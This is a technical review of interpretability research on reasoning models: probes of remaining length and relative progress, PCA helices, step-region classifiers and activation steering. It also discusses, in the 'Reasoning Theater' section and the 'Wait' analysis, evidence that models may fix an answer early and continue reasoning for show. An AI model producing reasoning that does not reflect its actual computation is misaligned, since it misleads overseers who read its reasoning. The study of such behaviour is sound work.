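A reasoning model often writes "Wait" before rechecking what it has just written, and more text usually follows. Merzouk and colleagues tested how their probe's estimate of remaining length responds to this retraction token. They used Qwen3-4B's 1,287 answers to GSM8K problems, because Llama-3.1-8B never wrote the word in its 1,313 answers. "Wait" appeared 55 times, in 45 of the answers. They measured how much the estimate changed from the previous token to each "Wait", and compared this with the change at 100 ordinary tokens from other answers, matched for position and for the probe's error over the whole answer.

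On average, the estimate rose by 72.8 tokens at "Wait" and fell by 0.7 at the control tokens. It rose at 95% of the "Wait" tokens and 48% of the controls. Of the 7,938 different tokens in these answers, "Wait" had the largest average rise.

The absolute estimates were much less impressive. In an example chosen by Merzouk and colleagues, the model had just written "25 years old" as though it were finishing. Over the previous six tokens, the probe had estimated that between 6 and 71 tokens remained, when the true number was about 800. The estimate jumped to 277 at "Wait" and stayed between 194 and 271 for the next six tokens. This was an extreme case, but 53 of the 55 events came from the quarter of answers on which the probe was least accurate, and the other two came from the next quarter. The test therefore shows bad estimates moving in the right direction, but it doesn't show that accurate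 estimates respond in the same way.

The jump also has a simpler explanation. If long stretches of text tend to follow "Wait" in the training data, the fitted probe will put a positive weight on whatever part of the hidden state represents that word. The estimate would then jump at every "Wait", whether or not the model internally represented that more text was coming. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which their control tokens don't rule out because they match the events on position and error but not on the word itself.

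Their other controls don't rule it out:

- **Text features:** The regression on the prompt's length and words, which achieved half of the prompt-end probe's improvement, never uses the answer. It can't show how much the per-token probe depends on words such as "Wait".
- **Shuffled labels:** Shuffling the remaining lengths within an answer breaks their link with the words as well as with everything else in the hidden state. A probe that relied entirely on words would fail this control too.
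- **Bottom layer:** The poor result of the bottom-layer probe shows that the current word can't explain the full probe's accuracy in general. The word could still explain what happens at 55 tokens, which hardly affect the average.

A better test would compare occurrences of "Wait" at similar positions. If the estimate rose more at those followed by longer endings, the probe would have to be using something besides the word.

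A probe that relied on the word "Wait" could still make useful forecasts. Merzouk and colleagues cite earlier work in which inserting "Wait" made models reason for longer, so a higher estimate after the word is often correct. But a jump in the probe's estimate would then be weak evidence that the model had revised an estimate of its own, and a poor test of whether the reconsideration was only for show.

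Eisenstadt and colleagues found the matching pattern in relative position. In one trace, their 32-billion-parameter model solves a counting problem and then, from token 665, solves it again with a different formula. Predicted progress drops clearly at that point, and they report that drops often coincide with this kind of self-checking. Such a drop is harder to attribute to a single word, but starting again also brings back phrases common early in a trace, so a probe could still be responding to the wording.

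Eisenstadt and colleagues also averaged the change in predicted progress at individual words across the dataset. "Again", "hmm", "wait" and "problem" lowered it most, while "right", "so" and "okay" raised it. They interpret the first group as signs of hesitation and the second as signs of growing confidence. "Problem" doesn't fit well, since it expresses no doubt. Traces often begin by restating the problem, so a probe that had learned where words usually occur would lower its estimate at that word. But "okay" raises the estimate even though many of the traces they print begin with it, which is evidence against this explanation. Without matched control tokens, we can't tell from the averages whether the probe is responding to hesitation and confidence or to where words usually occur.

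### Chance in the ending

Sampled continuations show how much of a probe's error comes from the random choices the model has yet to make. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues cut 500 MATH-500 traces from each of their three models at six points and had the model finish each of the 3,000 partial traces eight times, which gave 24,000 continuations per model. The eight endings imply eight relative positions for each cut, which lay this far from their mean on average:

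| Model | Average deviation in relative position |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.065 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 0.059 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.027 |

These figures are slightly too low, because the mean is calculated from the same eight values. If the values are normally distributed, dividing by $\sqrt{7/8}$ corrects this and raises the figures to about 0.070, 0.063 and 0.029.

The best probes' errors were about 0.14, 0.16 and 0.11 on the same scale. Independent errors partly cancel, so their squares add rather than the errors themselves, and subtracting one figure from the other would be wrong. If the two sources of error have similar distributions, chance accounts for very roughly a quarter of the squared error for Qwen3-0.6B, a sixth for DeepScaleR and 7% for Qwen3-4B.

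Most of the error therefore has another source. At least on MATH-500, the text written so far nearly determines how long Qwen3-4B's trace will be, so sampling many continuations and averaging their lengths could in principle give a much better forecast. A linear probe may fall short because the hidden state lacks the information, the information isn't in a linear form, or the probe has learned a shortcut such as counting. The spread of the continuations' lengths doesn't show which of these causes is responsible.

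### Outputs that never finish

Merzouk and colleagues drop every answer that reaches 1,024 tokens from both training and testing, because treating the limit as the final length would teach the probe to underestimate. With Llama-3.1-8B, this filter removed the following shares of the answers:

| Dataset | Training answers removed | Test answers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Count and Countdown | 0% | 0% |
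| GSM8K | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 4.8% | 14.0% |
| MATH | 14.6% | 16.0% |
| OpenThoughts-1k | 37.5% | 31.0% |

They didn't keep the corresponding figures for Olmo and Mistral.

Besides removing difficult cases, the filter makes the token count a better predictor of the remaining length than it would be in ordinary use. At token 900, any answer that passes the filter has at most 124 tokens left, while one that it removes might have thousands. A probe that tracked only the token count could learn to predict small values near the limit and would always be right. The effect should be strongest on OpenThoughts-1k, where many answers come close to the limit, and negligible on GSM8K.

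Survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for this situation, would use the fact that an unfinished answer was at least 1,024 tokens long. None of the three probe studies uses these methods. Merzouk and colleagues point out that their results don't show whether a model can tell that it is going to overrun.

Eisenstadt and colleagues also train only on traces that ended successfully. They want to shorten traces in which the model keeps reconsidering its answer, but these are the most likely to hit the limit and drop out of the training data. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues tested their probes on the long traces they had left out of training, and the best Qwen3-4B probe's error nearly doubled. This suggests that filtering the traces can hide large errors.

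### Models trained to report their own progress

When a model is fine-tuned to write its own progress percentages, people can read the estimate without access to the model's internals. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues trained their three models to do this using reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1. They split each trace into segments and inserted the percentage completed so far after each segment. In training, they gave the progress markers five times the weight of ordinary tokens.

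The masked version of the training hides some of the earlier markers so that the model can't just continue the series. The probability of hiding each marker rose from 0 to 0.5. On the mathematical benchmarks, this masking reduced Qwen3-4B's mean absolute error from 0.231 to 0.161, the best result of any fine-tuned model. Qwen3-0.6B improved only from 0.292 to 0.280, which is still worse than writing 50% every time.

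To test whether the models relied on their earlier progress reports, the researchers deleted those reports from 50 traces per model and had each model estimate its progress again at the same points. The masked Qwen3-4B had an error of 0.167 without the earlier reports and 0.175 with them, so it wasn't just continuing the series of earlier reports. The unmasked version relied on them somewhat, since its error rose from 0.239 to 0.264 without them.

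The masked Qwen3-4B also did better than the length baselines. Its error in that comparison was 0.162, while dividing the token position by the mean length for each set of problems gave 0.238. Another baseline extrapolates from the model's previous report. If the model reported 20% at token 1,000, implying a total of 5,000 tokens, the baseline predicts 25% at token 1,250. This baseline's error was 0.168, so each new report added little to the one before it. But its accuracy depends on the model's own earlier estimates.

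Fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B was worse than dividing by the mean length, with or without masking. The result for DeepScaleR is unclear because the paper gives the masked version's error on the math benchmarks as 0.295 in one table and 0.218 in another.

Qwen3-4B's advantage disappeared on 1,000 logic and spatial puzzles from BIG-Bench Extra Hard. The masked version had an error of 0.157, while dividing by the median length for each type of puzzle gave 0.061. For Qwen3-0.6B, the median baseline's error was below 0.01, so its traces must have been almost the same length within each type of puzzle. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues attribute the success of these baselines to regularities in the structure of the traces. A shared token limit could produce the same pattern by cutting traces off before they ended naturally. This would fit with the fine-tuned models solving almost none of the puzzles.

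The comparison with probes has no consistent winner on long traces either. These are the errors on mathematical traces above 16,000 tokens, in percentage points:

| Method | DeepScaleR-1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe | 32.0 | 15.0 | 13.7 |
| Fine-tuned model | 30.1 | 30.9 | 37.8 |
| Fine-tuned model with masking | 26.0 | 30.6 | 19.4 |
| Division by mean length | 31.7 | 22.2 | 36.7 |

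A constant guess of 50% would again be off by about 25 points, so every method for DeepScaleR failed this test. The probes for the two Qwen models did much better than both the constant guess and the length baseline, which is some of the best evidence that they read more than a token count. But the results come from only 30 to 40 long traces per model, and each figure in the first row is for the best of six probes, selected after all six had been tested.

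Training a model to report progress also lowers its accuracy on mathematics, though the reports themselves aren't the main reason. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on the three mathematical benchmarks fell from 62.7% to 58.1% with masked training, and to 57.6% when the researchers fine-tuned it on the same traces without any markers.

### Position and having the answer

Several studies have found that models reach the answer at widely varying fractions of the trace. Relative position is therefore not a reliable measure of how much of the problem a model has solved.

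In *The Evolution of Thought*, Wei, Pang and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces after each sentence, inserted the marker that ends the thinking stage and let the model write its answer. When they cut a trace early, the model often made up for the missing reasoning by writing a long answer that worked through the problem. As they allowed more reasoning, the answers became shorter, and eventually their length and content both settled.

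They call the point where both have settled the Reasoning Completion Point. To locate it, they sample 32 answers after each sentence $k$, convert them into vectors that represent their meaning, and fit a normal distribution $Q_k$ to the vectors. They compare it with $Q_\infty$, the distribution for cuts near the end of the trace. The completion point is the earliest cut at which the answer's length has stopped changing and its content is close to the final content:

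$$k_{\text{RCP}} = \min\left\{k : |L(k) - L(k-1)| \le \epsilon_c \ \text{ and } \ D_{\text{KL}}(Q_k \,\|\, Q_\infty) \le \epsilon_D\right\}$$

Here $L(k)$ is the length of the answer in sentences, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two distributions differ, and the two thresholds come from the variation near the end of the trace. The definition doesn't require the answer to be correct, since a model can settle on a wrong one.

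The completion point is usually where the final answer first appears in the trace, and its location is hard to predict from length. *Stop Spinning Wheels* (Wei, Pang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, marked where DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B first gave a definite answer to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The locations differed greatly between problems and between models, with no clear pattern. *DyCon* (2026) used a language model to find the first step containing the correct answer, and the fraction of the trace before that step also varied substantially between problems.

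Wei and colleagues built a detector that ends a model's reasoning when the end-of-thinking marker rises sharply in the model's ranking of likely next tokens, which tends to happen when the answer first appears. Across two years of AIME problems and a set of graduate-level science questions, the detector reduced Qwen3-8B's average output from 14,259 to 8,052 tokens. Accuracy was 66.7%, compared with 65.2% for full reasoning. When they stopped every trace at a fixed number of tokens, chosen to give a similar average output, accuracy was only 56.7%. The fixed limit cut off some problems before the model had reached an answer.

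This signal may also help explain how a position probe works. A model rescales its final hidden state, then computes the score for each possible next token as a weighted sum of the result, so the score for the end-of-thinking marker is itself nearly a linear probe. Eisenstadt and colleagues train their probe on the last layer, so it could get some of its accuracy from this score, which tends to rise when the model has an answer. The probe's estimate would then partly reflect whether the model has an answer, even though the training labels record only position.

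Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used probes to find out when a model's final answer becomes predictable. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly requires recalling facts, while GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions that require several steps of reasoning. Linear probes on a single token's hidden state were close to chance at predicting which option the model would choose. The researchers therefore used an attention probe, which takes a weighted average of all the hidden states so far at one layer:

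$$z = W_v \sum_t a_t h_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\,w_q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_s e^{\,w_q \cdot h_s}}$$

The vector $w_q$ sets each token's weight in the average, and $W_v$ converts the average into a score for each option. As a check, they interrupted the trace and prompted the model for its answer. Separately, they used another language model to classify whether the trace so far had reached an answer.

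On MMLU-Redux, the attention probe and the interrupted model predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the beginning of the trace, long before the reader could find it in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. They improved at almost the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, but for GPT-OSS there was still a gap between them, smaller than on the easier MMLU-Redux questions. So on an easy question, a model can have its answer at a relative position near 0 and write the rest of the trace without changing it.

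Linear probes fail to read the answer from a single token, but position probes do work on a single token, which suggests that position probes aren't reading the answer itself. They could still be reading whether the model has settled on an answer, which is simpler than which answer it has chosen. Running a position probe on easy questions, where the answer is fixed from the start, would test this. If the probe's position estimate were already high at the beginning of the trace, it would be reading something closer to having an answer than to position.

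Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations occurred almost only in responses where the attention probe's prediction shifted substantially at some point. This suggests that a word like "Wait" often accompanies real uncertainty. But the evidence was inconsistent on whether the shifts happened at the same moments as these hesitations within a trace, so we can't tell from this result what the jump in estimated remaining length means.

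Stopping each trace once the attention probe was confident enough saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. (A web summary, Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, gives a maximum of 68%.) To match the paper's savings, a rule based on relative position would have to stop about a fifth of the way through the easy traces and more than two thirds of the way through the hard ones. A position probe alone can't do this because it doesn't indicate whether the question is easy or hard.

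## Evidence from the shape of activations over a trace

A probe trained on token counts may learn to do little more than count tokens. Some researchers therefore leave position labels out. They collect the hidden states along a trace, find the directions in which those states vary most, and examine the resulting curve. The usual tool is principal component analysis (PCA). It subtracts the average hidden state $\bar h$ and finds the direction $v_1$ along which the states spread out most. It then finds the direction $v_2$, at right angles to $v_1$, with the most remaining spread, and so on. The token at position $t$ gets one coordinate per direction:

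$$c_j(t) = v_j \cdot (h_t - \bar h)$$

Plotting the first two or three PCA coordinates in token order shows the trace as a curve. PCA picks out whatever varies most, which could just as well be the topic or the size of the numbers in the text as position, whereas the labelled probes of Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues are trained to detect position directly.

### The Progress Helix

Rufail, Huang and colleagues, in *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models*, report that the curve is a helix that makes exactly one revolution over a reasoning chain. They studied Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen models on GSM8K and on a controlled recursive arithmetic task. After PCA, they used spectral analysis, which splits a series into waves that complete $k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ cycles over its length. The $k=1$ wave was the strongest, and its size grew from layer to layer, so the loops from successive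 layers form an elliptical cone. If the claim holds, the angle around the helix gives the relative position in the chain, so 90 degrees is a quarter of the way through.

They then changed the activations in three ways. Replacing the natural curve with a synthetic helix that turned at constant speed made the model's reasoning collapse. They attribute this to the same directions also carrying numeric content. Disabling the attention heads most responsible for the $k=1$ wave made outputs significantly longer. Moving the activations onto a helix whose speed they scaled by a factor $\gamma$ let them control output length, and accuracy was highest at $\gamma = 0.85$.

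All of these claims rest on an abstract on the website of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The abstract gives no sample sizes or accuracy figures, and it doesn't mention a null comparison (the same analysis run on data with no progress signal).

### Loops from random drift

A null comparison matters here because PCA can produce regular waves from pure noise. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a random walk, in which each point is the previous point plus an independent random step. They proved that when the walk has many steps and even more dimensions, its principal coordinates are cosines:

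$$c_j(t) \propto \frac{1}{j}\cos\left(\frac{\pi j t}{n}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps. However long the walk is, the first coordinate completes half a cycle and the second completes a full one. Coordinate $j$ accounts for a fraction $6/(\pi^2 j^2)$ of the variance, which is 61% for the first and 15% for the second. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely.

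Plotting the first two coordinates against each other gives a parabola, not a loop, because $\cos 2x = 2\cos^2 x - 1$. But a small change in the analysis gives a helix. Any path is the sum of a straight line from its first point to its last and a remainder that ends where it began. For a random walk, the remainder is a closed random walk, and its principal coordinates are ordinary sine and cosine waves. The two largest each complete one cycle, so together they form a circle, and they hold 61% of the remainder's variance. Adding the straight line back stretches the circle into a helix with exactly one revolution. Removing the overall trend before applying PCA would therefore produce this shape from noise. Rufail and colleagues don't say in their abstract whether they removed the trend.

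A dominant $k=1$ wave is even easier to get. A coordinate that rises in a straight line from the first token to the last has 61% of its variance at $k=1$, so any steady change over a trace, such as a growing token count, would produce this peak. Unless the researchers rescaled the layers, the wave's growth across layers could also come from hidden states getting larger as each layer adds its output to the residual stream.

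Neuroscientists have run into the same problem. Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* showed that PCA also finds oscillations in smooth signals and in brief signals that occur at shifted times. Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss this result in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*. Very different datasets can yield similar components, so a component's shape reveals little about what produced it. Dyer and Kording also cite evidence that jPCA, a related method that looks for rotations in neural recordings, can find rotations that don't exist.

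Hidden states are not exactly a random walk, since much of their content changes with every word. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also simulated walks with a pull back towards the origin:

$$x_t = (1-\alpha)\,x_{t-1} + \xi_t$$

In this formula $\xi_t$ is the random step and $\alpha$ is the strength of the pull, not a steering strength. Over 1,000 steps, the curves began to deviate visibly at $\alpha = 0.001$ and were unrecognisable at $\alpha = 0.1$. But when the pull differs between directions, those with the weakest pull come to dominate the result, so a small, slowly drifting part of the hidden state could still produce the waves.

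### Comparisons that could rule out drift

The most direct null comparison would use artificial series that drift as smoothly as real hidden states but in random directions. If the same analysis also found one revolution in those series, the shape would not be evidence of a progress signal. Shuffling the tokens of a real trace would be too weak a control, because it destroys smoothness along with any other structure that depends on token order.

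A second test would fit the PCA directions on some traces and apply them unchanged to others. A helix that the model uses should reappear in the new traces, while one fitted to a random walk would almost vanish, because independent random walks in thousands of dimensions drift in unrelated directions. The new traces should also differ in length, to separate progress from token count. If the angle tracks progress, it should be smaller in a longer trace at the same token count.

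The three interventions suggest that activity in these directions affects the output, but this could be true even if the one-revolution shape were an artifact of the analysis. The collapse under the synthetic helix is the least informative result, because the leading components hold much of the variance and overwriting them could disrupt reasoning whether or not they track progress. If Rufail and colleagues are right that numbers share these directions, the helix does not represent progress alone.

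The head ablation comes closer to the test Merzouk and colleagues asked for, since it removes natural activity instead of adding a vector. But other kinds of damage might also make a model repeat itself and write more. To rule this out, Rufail and colleagues would need to disable other heads with a similar overall effect on the residual stream and show that outputs did not get longer.

The speed factor gives the best evidence of the three, because a graded change in the helix gave control over length. Suppose that $\gamma$ multiplies the speed of rotation, as its name suggests. The imposed angle at token $t$ of an output with natural length $N$ is then

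$$\theta_t = 2\pi\gamma\,\frac{t}{N}$$

With $N = 1{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.85$, the helix would complete its turn at token 1,176 instead of token 1,000, so the output should be longer. But the researchers would have to estimate $N$ in advance, perhaps from an earlier run on the same problem, and the result would depend partly on that estimate. It is also unclear whether accuracy at 0.85 was higher than the unmodified model's or only higher than at the other speeds.

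### A region for each step

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) looked for separate regions instead of a continuous curve. They used three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, the instruction-following model and DeepSeek's reasoning model. Each model solved GSM8K problems in a fixed format, with numbered steps ("Step 1", "Step 2") and a marker before the final answer. They saved the hidden state at the token just before each marker and trained one linear classifier per step to distinguish it from all the others, using step numbers as labels rather than token positions.

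The classifier for Step 1 was over 99% accurate at every layer. Later steps could be reliably distinguished only in deeper layers. For Step 5, accuracy at the lowest layer was between 58% and 77%, depending on the model, and it passed 90% only after layer 6. The base model already had this structure, so reasoning training didn't create it. Reasoning training made the state before the final answer easier to recognise at the lowest layer, where accuracy was 99%, compared with 93% for the base model.

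A model about to write "Step 4" has to represent the number 4, so high accuracy in this format is not surprising. Sun and colleagues therefore removed the formatting instructions and applied the same classifiers at paragraph breaks and other natural boundaries. At the best layer for each step, the classifiers were still 83% to 93% accurate, and accuracy was similar when answers that used "Step" labels were left out. Classifiers trained on shuffled labels reached only 59%.

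They conclude that the regions reflect reasoning progress, but token count is a simpler explanation. A fifth paragraph comes after more tokens than a second one, and shuffling the labels breaks their link with token count as well as with reasoning. A fairer test would compare different steps that begin at the same token position, but the main results include no such control.

Sun and colleagues also used the regions to change output length. They averaged the difference between the state before the final answer and the states before the steps to get a vector pointing towards the end. Adding this vector shortened the reasoning and subtracting it lengthened it, roughly in line with steering strength up to 0.8. Up to a strength of 0.4, accuracy changed by only about 1%. Beyond 0.8, the model repeated the same steps in a loop, which added length but no further reasoning. Because moving the state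 along a straight line can control length, the length control that Rufail and colleagues report isn't specific evidence for a helix.

Step numbers also have the same weakness as token counts, because they measure distance from the start and not the fraction completed. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, point out that Step 2 may set up the problem in one solution and contain the main calculation in another. They place step $j$ of a solution with $L$ steps (two or more) into one of $K$ phases:

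$$b = 1 + \text{round}\left(\frac{(j-1)(K-1)}{L-1}\right)$$

When solutions are divided into five phases, the second of three steps and the fifth of nine both fall in phase 3. This makes solutions of different lengths comparable, and He and colleagues base their phase-specific steering on it. But the phase is still a measure of relative position, counted in steps instead of tokens.

### Progress as movement

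Another approach measures how much the hidden state changes rather than where it is. In the final layer of the instruction-following Llama model, Sun and colleagues found that the state moved about 170 units between Steps 1 and 2 in both correct and incorrect solutions. Between the last step and the answer marker, however, it moved 115 units on average in correct solutions and 102 in incorrect ones. A classifier using late movement and the state before the answer ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one up to 87% of the time, where chance is 50%. *Evaluating and Understanding LLM Reasoning via Geometric Progress* (2026) cites other work in which changes over the course of reasoning predict correctness.

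Some of this accuracy may come from recognising hard questions. He and colleagues sampled 32 answers per question from four models and trained probes to predict correctness from the hidden state. When they pooled answers to different questions, the probes ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 66% to 72% of the time, averaged over the models on each of three benchmarks. Among answers to the same question, the probes did so 51% to 55% of the time. He and colleagues didn't test Sun and colleagues' measure of movement, but Sun and colleagues also pooled answers to different questions.

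Yan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *UPAIR*, go further and define progress as movement. They divide a trace into steps at blank lines and calculate

$$\Phi_t = \delta(z_t, z_{t-1}) + \lambda\,\lvert I_t - 2I_{t-1} + I_{t-2}\rvert$$

The vector $z_t$ is the hidden state averaged over the last quarter of the layers and over all the text up to step $t$, and $\delta$ is the angle between two vectors. $I_t$ compares the total distance the averaged state moves from layer to layer with the straight-line distance between its start and end points. The second term therefore measures how unevenly this movement changes between steps, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Yan and colleagues treat progress as stopped when $\Phi$ stays below 0.01 for two steps.

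This measure doesn't distinguish a finished trace from a stuck one, so the method combines it with the uncertainty of a smaller model that reads the trace and assigns probabilities to possible answers. If uncertainty is high and the hidden state is still moving, the method lets the reasoning continue. If uncertainty is high but movement has stopped, it classifies the trace as stagnant and changes the probabilities of words associated with reflection. If uncertainty is low and movement has stopped, the trace is a candidate for ending.

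Across three models and five benchmarks, 80.3% of the traces classified as stagnant had wrong answers. The classification flagged 64.3% of all wrong traces and 5.4% of correct ones. However, in a later test in the same paper, with the same smaller model, it flagged 82.1% of wrong traces and 32.9% of correct ones. Those rates would mean far more false alarms, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

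The full system raised QwQ-32B's score on the AIME 2025 competition from 15 to 20 of 30 problems. Applying the same word adjustments to every trace lowered it to 12, so choosing which traces to change clearly mattered. It is less clear that movement is what identifies them. Because $z_t$ averages over the whole text, adding $s$ tokens with average state $\bar x$ to a text of $T$ tokens with average $m$ changes the average by

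$$\frac{s}{T+s}\,(\bar x - m)$$

A 50-token step added after 500 tokens makes up about 9% of the new average, but the same step added after 5,000 tokens makes up only about 1%. Measured movement therefore tends to shrink as the trace grows, even if each new step differs from the earlier text as much as the previous step did. A trace classified as stagnant may simply be long and still uncertain, often because the problem is hard. Comparing $\Phi$ with a plain token limit, or averaging over only the latest step, would show whether the measure detects anything more than length.

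## Experiments that steer along the probed direction

Two studies have added a progress direction to a model's hidden states to see whether the output gets longer or shorter. Eisenstadt and colleagues steered reasoning models towards the end of their traces and counted correct answers under strict token limits. Merzouk and colleagues steered an ordinary chat model in both directions and measured length but not correctness. Both interventions changed how much the models wrote. In the first study, however, the intervention is little more than a fixed adjustment to the score of each possible next token, and such an adjustment can shorten a trace even in a model that doesn't track its progress.

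### Pushing the last layer towards the end

Eisenstadt and colleagues used the two distilled DeepSeek models they had probed, which have 32 billion parameters (Qwen-32B) and 8 billion (Llama-8B). They trained the probe weights $\theta$ on 80 MATH-500 problems or 30 from GSM8K, and tested steering on 420 and 300 others. During generation they replaced the last layer's hidden state $h$ with $h + \alpha\theta$, which moves the probe's prediction $\hat p$ to

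$$\theta \cdot (h + \alpha\theta) = \hat{p} + \alpha \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The paper doesn't give $\lVert\theta\rVert$, so we can't tell how far along the trace a given $\alpha$ is supposed to move the model. The same $\alpha$ may also push one model much harder than the other.

They compared steering with three alternatives:

- **Base model:** the usual prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer in a box.
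- **Shortest of five:** five samples at a temperature of 0.6, keeping the shortest. This takes roughly five times the computation.
- **Concise prompt:** a request to present the calculations without unnecessary elaboration and to stop right after the answer.

They also combined the concise prompt with steering. Each response had a limit of 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens on MATH-500, and 256, 512 or 1,024 on GSM8K. For each setting they report how many responses contained a boxed answer and how many of those answers were correct. Subtracting the second from the first gives the number of wrong answers, which the table shows in brackets after the number correct, for the 420 MATH-500 problems:

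| Method | Qwen-32B, 512 tokens | 1,024 | 2,048 | Llama-8B, 512 tokens | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36 (2) | 154 (2) | 278 (2) | 6 (0) | 47 (7) | 112 (10) |
| Shortest of five | 54 (5) | 146 (3) | 294 (11) | 29 (2) | 95 (9) | 137 (19) |
| Concise prompt | 53 (6) | 211 (3) | 316 (5) | 50 (5) | 107 (10) | 153 (19) |
| Steering, α = 100 | 100 (6) | 201 (12) | 284 (12) | 26 (4) | 70 (7) | 102 (11) |
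| Concise prompt and α = 100 | 148 (12) | 256 (34) | 300 (37) | 91 (27) | 124 (46) | 142 (50) |

### What a tight limit rewards

The most striking result is Qwen-32B's at 512 tokens, where steering raised the number of correct answers from 36 to 100. But the unsteered model gave an answer to only 38 of the 420 problems before the limit cut it off, and a response without an answer scores the same as a wrong one. The number correct is the number answered times the share of answers that are right:

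$$36 = 38 \times 94.7\%, \qquad 100 = 106 \times 94.3\%$$

So the whole gain came from more responses reaching an answer within the limit, and the answers were no more likely to be right. Any method that shortens responses will do well on this test unless it ruins most of the answers. Asking for brevity also helped. Eisenstadt and colleagues' largest reported improvement over the base model, 1,416%, is Llama-8B going from 6 correct answers to 91 at the same limit.

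Steering's advantage shrinks as the token limit rises. With steering, Qwen-32B solved 64 more problems at 512 tokens, 47 more at 1,024 and 6 more at 2,048. At 2,048 tokens, the concise prompt alone did considerably better. Even at that limit, the unsteered model left 140 problems unanswered, so the MATH-500 results can't show how steering affects accuracy when a model has enough tokens to finish.

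On GSM8K at 1,024 tokens, unsteered Qwen-32B answered 298 of the 300 problems and got 285 right. With $\alpha = 100$, it answered 299 and again got 285 right. Steering didn't change this model's accuracy on these easy problems, so the benefit was that it used fewer tokens. Some of the savings are large. In one printed example, the unsteered model takes 1,872 tokens to compute the ninth Fibonacci number, including a detour through a formula based on the golden ratio, while the steered model takes 293.

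### More wrong answers

Eisenstadt and colleagues state that steering produces more correct answers "without an increase in the error rate". This is right for Qwen-32B on MATH-500 with a 512-token limit, where about 5% of the answers were wrong before steering and about 6% after, but not at the higher limits. At 1,024 tokens, the share of wrong answers rose from 1.3% to 5.6%. At 2,048, it rose from 0.7% (2 of 280) to 4.1% (12 of 296), and when they added steering to the concise prompt, it rose from 1.6% (5 of 321) to 11.0% (37 of 337).

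At 2,048 tokens, the steered model answered 16 more problems than the base model, getting 6 more right and 10 more wrong. The increase in wrong answers doesn't necessarily mean that steering turned correct answers into wrong ones. The additional problems were probably harder than average, and these results are consistent with the steered model keeping all of the base model's correct answers and failing on most of the new problems.

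This explanation doesn't work when steering is combined with the concise prompt. There too, steering added 16 answers, but the number correct fell by 16, from 316 to 300. Wrong new answers can't lower that number, so the model must have failed at least 16 problems that it had solved with the prompt alone. Using both the prompt and steering to shorten the reasoning seems to have removed some that the model needed.

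### Weaker results on the smaller model

Llama-8B gained less from steering. The concise prompt beat steering at all three limits on MATH-500, by 24 correct answers at the lowest limit and 51 at the highest. At 2,048 tokens, steering reduced the number of correct answers both on its own (from 112 to 102) and when added to the concise prompt (from 153 to 142). These drops could be chance, since steering one twentieth as strongly ($\alpha = 5$) also lost 10 correct answers at 1,024 tokens. The rise in wrong answers from 19 to 50 is less likely to be chance.

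The wrong-answer counts for this model are also incomplete, because it often didn't box its answer. At 2,048 tokens, 273 of the base model's responses ended on their own, but only 122 contained a boxed answer. At least 151 finished responses therefore had no boxed answer to grade.

Steering Llama-8B towards the end of its output on GSM8K reduced the number of responses that ended on their own within 1,024 tokens, from 247 to 223 with the standard prompt and from 273 to 211 with the concise one. Yet Eisenstadt and colleagues report that the average length with the concise prompt fell from about 500 tokens to under 350. If that average covered all 300 responses, including the 89 that ran past 1,024 tokens, the 211 that finished would average at most 66 tokens. But only 70 of those finished within 256 tokens, so the average must leave out the unfinished responses, unless it comes from separate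 runs. Steering seems to have shortened the responses that ended while stopping others from ending.

A second group found the same failure. *Adaptive Overclocking* (2025) reran fixed steering on both models with the same numbers of training and test problems, and added SVAMP, a set of reworded arithmetic problems. These are Llama-8B's results at 1,024 tokens, on 300 problems each:

| Steering strength | GSM8K correct | GSM8K ended | SVAMP correct | SVAMP ended |
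|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 130 | 185 | 160 |
| α = 50 | 192 | 145 | 202 | 178 |
| α = 100 | 86 | 77 | 68 | 62 |

Steering helped at half strength, but performance collapsed at full strength. The model mostly failed to reach an answer rather than rushing to a wrong one. The number of wrong answers on GSM8K rose only from 9 to 10. Qwen-32B did not collapse at $\alpha = 100$, which fits the suspicion that the same $\alpha$ does not represent the same steering strength in both models.

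The two studies' absolute scores don't match, though. Unsteered Qwen-32B solves 36 MATH-500 problems within 512 tokens in the original paper and 1 in the rerun. Unsteered Llama-8B solves 40 GSM8K problems within 1,024 tokens in the original and 174 in the rerun. *Adaptive Overclocking* doesn't explain the difference, so only comparisons within each study are safe.

### A fixed bonus for each token

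Steering at the last layer is simple enough to work out on paper. To choose the next token, the model multiplies its final hidden state by an output matrix $W$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and gets one score per token. Adding the vector changes the scores to

$$W(h + \alpha\theta) = Wh + \alpha W\theta$$

The second term doesn't depend on $h$. It is the same list of bonuses and penalties at every position of every trace, whatever the problem is and however far the model has got. Write $s_v$ for the entry of $W\theta$ that belongs to token $v$. After the scores have become probabilities, the odds between two tokens $u$ and $v$ are

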